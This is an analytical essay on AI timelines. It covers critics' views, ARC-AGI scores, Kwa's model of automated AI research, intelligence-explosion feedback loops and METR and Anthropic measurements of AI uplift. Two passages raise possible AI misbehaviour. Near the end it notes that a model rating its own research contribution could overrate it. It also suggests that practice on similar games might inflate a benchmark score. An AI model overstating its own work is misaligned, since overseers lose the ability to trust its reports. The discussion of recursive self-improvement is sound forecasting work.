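Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks current methods mainly lack a model of the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an agent should learn to predict what will happen next and how its own actions would change it, largely by watching, as infants do. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

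Evidence from robotics supports LeCun's claim that the gap exists. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended jobs with one. But an AI that replaces a company's programmers doesn't need to handle objects, so LeCun's argument matters most for milestones that include physical work and least for the automation of AI research.

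Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasizes abstraction. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks work well on cases like those in their training data and become unreliable outside them. He wanted to combine them with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to any input, as algebra does. In September 2026, he was still disputing that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a related gap on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

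Today's agents partly work around neural networks' difficulty with exact rules by writing and running programs. Marcus could fairly call this the combination of networks and rules he asked for. Who gets the credit doesn't affect a forecast date, as long as the combined system can do the work.

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He considered the remaining problems solvable but difficult. He had learned from self-driving cars that once a system works 90% of the time, each further improvement, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as reaching 90%. Toby Ord's half-life model assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Under that assumption, an agent with a 1% chance of ruining the task at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it catches and repairs nine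 of every ten such mistakes, its success rate rises to about 90%. An agent can therefore become much more reliable by checking its own work, without any new way of learning.

In the same month, Karpathy said that AI agents "just don't work". About three months later he had changed his mind, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving 80% of it to agents in December, though he warned that they still made unchecked assumptions and rarely asked for clarification. By October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he was saying that the most advanced systems could do years of expert work in weeks. These views are compatible because his ten-year estimate covered much more than programming, but one of the weaknesses he had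 pointed to shrank within months.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

Patel remained sceptical through 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that if a humanlike learner were close, there would be little point in building so many training environments for particular skills. Earlier in 2026 he would probably still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months.

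Patel still thinks the gaps are real, but he now doubts that automating AI research requires closing them, in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Ord had pointed out that AI showed very little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees, but replies that AI made this progress without that ability. He thinks the lack will matter even less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

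Cindy Wu, responding on X, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of making AGI, because a model can score well on a bad measure without becoming more capable. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that methods developed for narrow tests often turn out to be general. The Transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation.

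Nathan Lambert, who researches language models, accepts much of Patel's premise but not his conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without producing models that are "dramatically different in nature".

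Patel's new position is close to what the AI 2027 forecaster told him in June 2025. The last step in his argument is the weakest. Models have become much better at predicting text, but Patel wrote in June 2026 that it wasn't clear they had become much more sample-efficient in training. Automated researchers could therefore keep improving the usual scores and produce stronger models that still need large amounts of training data. For Patel's forecast to hold, either automated researchers must also find a better way for models to learn, which may depend on research taste, or the existing kind of model must be enough.

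### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

François Chollet, then at Google, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The first model to score well was an early version of OpenAI's o3, about five years later.

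The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. This version kept the grids but used puzzles in which several rules interact or the right rule depends on context. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Players must discover the controls and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

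| Benchmark | Best AI score at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while The Next Web objected that the higher score came from the harness and not the model.

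The lower score is more useful for comparing models. A timeline forecast is about what AI can do with any available software, so the higher score is more relevant, provided that nobody built knowledge of the games into the harness. The 37-point difference also somewhat supports Kokotajlo's suggestion, because better context management greatly improved performance on unfamiliar games without changing the weights, although a game is far shorter than six months in a job.

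Astra may have become nearly as efficient a learner as people are, or its developers may have trained it on many similar games. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing them but not from practicing on similar ones, and small games that a computer can replay and score are ideal for such practice. A generally efficient learner should also pick up unfamiliar work quickly. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, was among the models that failed in November to meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This suggests that Astra's general learning ability improved less than its ARC-AGI-3 score implied, though employees also need other abilities.

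When AI systems pass a benchmark and sceptics propose a harder one, critics often accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Kokotajlo complained in 2025 that AI had spent ten years overcoming one supposed limitation after another. Replacing a test is fair if the sceptic is still trying to measure the same ability, can explain how a system might pass the old test without it, and says in advance which result on the new test would change their mind, because otherwise no result can count against the claim.

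Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, passing a single benchmark could not show that a system is AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is. But sceptics should worry that the first benchmark lasted about five years, the second about one year and the third about six months.

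### Tests of learning

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he wanted to see how AI performance rises with the time spent on a task, compared with human performance. METR made such a comparison in 2024 with *RE-Bench*, a set of machine-learning research problems. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. The experts narrowly overtook them at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32. Those agents are now long out of date. If current agents still level off after a day or two while people continue to improve, the gap in learning is real over that period. If they keep pace with people for a month, a month-long research project may not require any new way of learning. Such tests are expensive, but developers could reuse the same problems for every time limit.

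An agent can also improve over time just by trying more solutions. To separate this from learning, a company could give an agent 50 related assignments, with feedback after each, and also give the last ten to a fresh copy. If the experienced agent did no better than the fresh one, it would have learned nothing useful from the first 40. New employees could do the same assignments to show how quickly people improve.

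Patel proposes testing sample efficiency by measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Testers should count hours of play separately from computing. The system EfficientZero would probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours, but it practises on dozens of simulated steps for every real one. Simulated practice still counts as a workaround, because developers can buy more computing when real experience is scarce. It will be harder to use where nobody can build a good simulation.

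Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). But his median for full automation is 2040, and he gives only about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Success at games and laundry would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Failure would count against both, but much more against Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027.

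## How AI research could speed itself up, and what could hold it back

The shortest timelines to superintelligence rely on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, and the research produces better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even without more chips or staff. But improvements get harder to find, experiments need computing power, and some tasks may still have to wait for people. A simple model can show how these forces combine.

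### A model with eight inputs

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters. Kwa's has eight, and two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is algorithmic efficiency, and S′ is how fast it improves. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (C × S) grows. A higher S raises f, which in turn raises S′, creating a feedback loop.

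| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Algorithmic efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| f | Share of research tasks AI can do | 25–50% in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | How strongly research output responds to labour (α) and to compute (ζ) | Together 0.8–1, with α making up 12–35% of the total |
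| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.3–1 |
| v | How quickly rising effective compute automates tasks | 1/v is 1.5–4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from today's f |

Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses". His simulations draw each uncertain input at random from its range, and the median date for AI that can do 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. His model assumes that the share of this work AI can do never reaches 100%, one of several deliberately conservative assumptions.

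### What automation adds

The formula L / (1 − f) comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, researchers can spend all their time on the other half and finish twice as much. If AI does 99%, they finish 100 times as much.

Research output grows much less than this. Extra researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments, so the model raises labour to the power α. Kwa's ranges allow α to be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.35.

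| Tasks automated | Labour multiplied by | Output if α = 0.1 | Output if α = 0.25 | Output if α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Going from 90% to 99% automation raises output by the same factor as going from 0% to 90%. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest effect until AI takes over the last few tasks.

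Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related limit. A project can only use as much labour as its methods of coordination can handle, because somebody has to divide the research among workers, coordinate them and combine their results. Anthropic's agent teams are one such method. These methods have usually kept up with the supply of researchers, but automation could increase that supply much faster than before.

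### Why each gain gets harder

Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of efficiency:

S′ / S = research output / S^β

Each time efficiency doubles, research output must rise by a factor of 2^β to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. That means 23% more output if β is 0.3, 57% more if it is 0.65, and twice as much if it is 1.

Suppose α is 0.25 and both ζ and β are 0.65, all within Kwa's ranges. Efficiency grows fivefold a year, so output has to grow by 5^0.65, or 2.8-fold, each year to keep that pace. Doubling the staff and multiplying compute by 2.6 raises output only 2.2-fold. Automation has to supply the remaining factor of 1.3, which with α at 0.25 requires 2.7 times as much labour every year. But if AI's share of tasks rises from 37.5% to 60%, labour grows only 1.6-fold, so growth in efficiency slows. In Kwa's simulations too, efficiency grows very fast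 but slightly slower than exponentially. Automation in this model offsets part of the growing difficulty but doesn't cause an explosion.

### Where the 2032 date comes from

The formula for years remaining gives a date close to Kwa's. If f starts at 37.5%, the middle of his range, and 1/v is 2.85, raising f to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Kwa's median is later mainly because compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029.

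In the same calculation, automation reaches 99% around the end of 2028 if 1/v is 1.5, and in spring 2034 if 1/v is 4.2. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, v and β affect the date most. Setting β to 0.9 delays the median to 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 before the median reaches 2036. The balance between labour and compute matters less because both grow quickly.

Under Kwa's assumptions, most of the growth in research output comes from compute, which grows roughly 1,000-fold between 2026 and 2035. With ζ at 0.65, this raises research output about 90-fold, while hiring and automation together raise it five- to sixfold. A shortage of chips, power or money would therefore push back the 2032 date, even if AI automated tasks on schedule.

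Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier data, but he thinks this probably isn't feasible. AI automated very little research before 2025, so earlier data would show almost none of the effect he models. People can still check the model's predictions, however. The model starts from 37.5% automation in January 2026, when AI would make labour 1.6 times as productive. With the middle value of v, that multiple rises to 2.5 by January 2027. Kwa's fastest and slowest values give 4.3 and 2.1. A measured multiple of 1.7 at that date would suggest that v is below his range or that effective compute is growing more slowly than he assumed.

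### Whether labour can replace experiments

An AI company tests ideas by training models, often many small ones. The compute available for these experiments could limit research no matter how many automated researchers the company runs. Kwa combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics that multiplies powers of the inputs. In this function, if compute stays constant, adding labour always produces more research, but each addition helps less than the one before.

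This may be too generous or not generous enough, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by designing smaller experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research output hits a ceiling however much labour is added, because ideas still need testing. A CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function covers the whole range, including the borderline case of σ = 1, which is Cobb-Douglas.

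The next table shows how much research output rises if compute stays constant, with labour and compute weighted equally.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.87 (slight complements) | 2.9 | 6.8 | 102 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

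The 0.87 figure corresponds to the AI Futures Project's median estimate. The group rejected Cobb-Douglas because it implies that infinite compute would bring infinite progress. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, and he points out that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models. In the table, σ = 1 and σ = 0.87 give similar results over that range, but a σ of 0.5 would change the forecast much more.

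Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee, and these companies did. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

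The result reverses if research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the best models. These experiments grew so quickly that each one became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that people couldn't replace the experiments. The estimate under this assumption was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour would add almost nothing without extra experiments.

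Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the wages are estimated from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but calculating compute prices another way lowers the 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. They also assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. A different constant ratio wouldn't affect σ, but they warn that a ratio that changed over time could make the estimate based on frontier experiments badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Outsiders can hardly know whether the ratio stayed constant for a decade when they disagree this much about a single year.

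Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, AI could improve explosively with a fixed stock of chips only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, which they consider fairly implausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence on whether compute would limit progress mixed. Results from small experiments may not carry over to the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. If AI became steadily better at such extrapolation, it would need fewer large experiments.

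### Choosing the right experiments

Researchers also learn more from the same compute when they choose their experiments well. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Kwa's model doesn't treat it separately, but can be used to estimate how much it might matter. If AI's better choices made each experiment twice as informative, the effect would be like doubling research compute. With ζ at 0.65, research output would rise about 1.6-fold. Achieving the same increase through labour alone would take six times as much labour if α is 0.25.

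Ryan Greenblatt guesses that much better research taste and perfect execution could make experiments more than 100 times as useful. In the same calculation, that would raise output 20-fold, while automating 99% of tasks would raise it 3.2-fold. He reasons that the best employee at an AI company probably uses compute ten times as well as the median one, so an AI twice as far above the best would use it 100 times as well. He sees no sign of gains levelling off within the human range, but nobody has observed anything beyond it. An AI with excellent taste would still need to run experiments whose results are hard to predict.

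Thousands of fast agents with poor research taste, by contrast, would compete for the same chips, and people would have to choose among their proposals. The company could then automate nearly all of its coding and still make progress only as fast as its best human researchers could make decisions.

Evidence on how well current models make research decisions is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff in November, the staff found none of them useful. Judging the next step in an existing project is probably easier than designing a good project from scratch, so AI may have acquired only part of the judgment that research requires.

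### The dispute over AI 2027

Amdahl's law was also central to a 2025 dispute about the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI or additional compute. It then assumed that AI would make this research many times faster. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to those speed-ups.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Time to next milestone, people alone | Time at this speed-up | Most work that can stay at human speed |
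|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | 8 months | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 9 months | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 5 months | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | 0.05% |

A limit of 0.05% is one hour in a working year. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argued that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. He also distrusted the estimates of how long people would need. The table's 95-year estimate, for example, has an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years.

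The forecast had already addressed part of this objection with the example of an AI that chose experiments superbly but couldn't speed up the work of carrying them out, which took half of researchers' time. In that example, better choices alone could still more than double the rate of progress. Newman replied that this works if progress is the product of two factors, but that AI research consists of many different activities, and good choices can't compensate for every slow one.

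In the comments, Greenblatt gave a better reply, which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, supported. The later milestones require AI to match or beat people at practically every activity in AI research, including any that would otherwise be a bottleneck. A system that left 10% of the work to people wouldn't count as a superhuman AI researcher. Newman accepted this in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

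The definition settles what happens after the milestone, but it makes the milestone harder to reach because developers must first automate even the task that is hardest to automate. Newman therefore thought he might allow more time for the early milestones. Lifland expected abilities to arrive closer together than Newman did. Coding projects that last months have few intermediate results that a program can check, so an AI that mastered them would probably have learned to handle vague work in general. By this argument, coding will be automated late, and the remaining tasks will follow soon after.

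Whether compute would limit the speed-up remained in dispute. A commenter on Newman's second post suggested imagining a company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly, so much better and faster researchers should bring a large speed-up. The comparison shows that labour matters today, but if labour and compute are complements, adding researchers helps less than taking them away hurts.

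### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without creating a self-sustaining loop, in which progress keeps accelerating with constant compute and human staff. Even full automation isn't sufficient for such a loop if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

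In Kwa's model, the loop never sustains itself. If L and C stay constant, doubling efficiency raises labour by at most a factor of 2^v and research output by at most 2^(αv). Keeping growth constant requires output to rise by a factor of 2^β, so αv would have to exceed β. The largest αv in his ranges is 0.35 / 1.5 = 0.23, and the smallest β is 0.3. His 2032 date therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but it can't be evidence against one either, because his conservative assumptions rule it out in advance.

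Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI research is fully automated, when each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

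Accounting for experiment compute could reverse this result. In a Cobb-Douglas model with constant compute, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the inputs, so an r of 1.9 sustains the loop only if that share is above 53%, and an r of 1.2 only if it is above 83%. Kwa assumes a share of 12 to 35%. An explosion after full automation would require labour to matter much more than that, or AI to become much better at replacing or choosing experiments.

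Full automation may also be unnecessary. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a loop in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks but never all of them. The loop sustains itself only if both the share of tasks AI can do and the research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only the share grows, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

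For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates a return that must exceed 1. The return is 3.45 for the share of tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

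This 49% is probably too high as an overall probability, because the model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, not experiments. If experiments entered in Cobb-Douglas form with even a 7% share, the central estimate for efficiency would fall below 1. Tadepalli is also more optimistic than Kwa about partial automation. Kwa assumes that extra work on automated tasks can't compensate at all for slow human ones, while Tadepalli assumes that it partly can. Tadepalli's assumption alone makes the return for the share of tasks 2.6 times as high.

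### How close the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and co-authors, estimates whether today's loop is strong enough. Progress sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham's team assumes that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. So for the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15% (1 / 6.5).

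Cunningham's team estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit in early 2025 was uncertain and perhaps zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The true gain may be well below 9%, because the team considers the fourfold figure very likely too high and labour is only one part of research effort.

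That leaves the loop below the 15% it needs, but this threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow. Throughout the table, research effort grows threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 9% |
| 10-fold (highest estimate the paper lists) | 7% |

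At the highest rates, the 9% would already be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return to research and raises the threshold again.

The 9% is also an average, and the gain per point may be higher for the latest models. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have brought a 19% gain. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

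Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency, but further progress would depend on the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company could see several months of rapid acceleration while AI made the easy improvements. The gains might also be narrow, since AI could improve quickly at optimizing algorithms without becoming much better at work that has no clear measure of success.

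Better measurements of how labour and experiments combine would narrow the range of forecasts. Cunningham's team suggests asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. But the theories' predictions may be too close for a survey to distinguish. With equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held constant, doubling labour raises output 1.47-fold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.33-fold if it is 0.5.

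A larger change in labour would give a clearer answer, and AI agents may make it affordable. A company could randomly assign some teams 100 times as many agents as others while giving every team the same compute for experiments. Under the same assumptions, the teams with more agents would achieve ten times as much as the others if σ is 1, but only twice as much if it is 0.5.

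## Measuring whether AI already speeds up AI research

Until a company runs such an experiment, people must infer AI's effect on research from weaker evidence. They have timed programmers, polled researchers, measured code output and tracked how quickly one company's models improve. The results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because these methods measure different things.

Uplift and acceleration are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times more productive people are at their work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster a developer's models improve than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. A company could have a tenfold uplift but only a twofold acceleration, because its research also depends on computing power. It could also accelerate without any uplift, for example by hiring many more researchers.

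### Timing programmers

In July 2025, METR published a randomized trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

Those developers used the models of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of current models. The developers' beliefs about AI's effect differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, which is still relevant because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

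METR ran a second trial in late 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR had reason to think these estimates understated the gains, because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks. METR (2026) noted in February that such trials were becoming more expensive as developers gave up more by working without AI. As AI becomes more useful, it also gets harder to find people who will work without it for comparison.

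### Asking people and reading transcripts

The same February note used a cheaper method, based on 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members working with Anthropic's coding agent in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the note compared these estimates with the time people spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

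These figures cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so they don't measure overall productivity gains. Suppose such tasks used to take up 30% of someone's week and AI makes them ten times faster. The same work now takes 70% + 3% = 73% of a week, so overall productivity rises by a factor of less than 1.4.

People also take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. An engineer might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold gain in speed, but if the dashboard wasn't worth building before, the hour may have produced no more value than any other hour of work. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median reported gain in speed was threefold. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on how METR worded the question.

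Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

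Anthropic has asked its employees similar questions with each new generation of models. Fewer than 20 people answered for Claude Opus 4.6, and they reported an average uplift of about 2.5-fold. In a Slack poll about Mythos Preview, 130 people reported about fourfold. By October 2026, the figure had reached about 12-fold for the best internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

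In May, METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used the Opus 4.6 survey in an official risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the later Slack polls very weak evidence too, because employees answered with little effort and a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the company.

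The polls may still be useful for comparing one model with the next. If employees exaggerate by the same factor every time, a rise from fourfold to 12-fold means uplift tripled. But nobody has checked whether the exaggeration is constant, and the questions and the people answering them may have changed.

### Counting code and automated work

Company records don't depend on workers' memories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

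METR (2026) examined this figure in July. If the new code were as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models would all imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. But AI might write more than twice as much code as a person for the same task. People might also be using AI to produce a lot of low-stakes code that is only 5 to 20% as valuable as normal code, or writing some code mainly for fun.

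Suppose an engineer who used to write one unit of code now writes eight. Two are ordinary work and the other six are each worth a tenth as much, so the total value is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. If the code is also twice as long as it needs to be, the true gain is 1.3-fold. The eightfold increase in code could therefore reflect anything from a small gain to a very large one.

Anthropic has also published results from tests of its models. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. These results show that Claude is getting better at engineering, but a 52-fold gain on a test doesn't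 mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster, since its engineers had presumably already made the code for those models efficient.

In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate the index.

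Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what the index could mean for speed, which the index doesn't measure. If 26% of the work took people no time, they would finish all of it about 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd extrapolated the index and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 99% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points, of the kind METR uses for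 success rates, gets there by June 2027.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is its agents' rising success rate on real research tasks. Like Anthropic's coding tests, this is evidence of ability but doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate progress. The horizons he infers from benchmark scores are at least 33 times longer than those he finds in real work at OpenAI and Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

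If real work stays 20 months behind benchmark scores, any acceleration in the scores would also appear in real work 20 months later. Naam's criticism is more serious if the gap is widening, because benchmark scores could then accelerate while real work didn't. OpenAI's own success rates are some evidence that the gap is widening, since the 80% horizon they imply barely rose between March and October, but that estimate is very uncertain.

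### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

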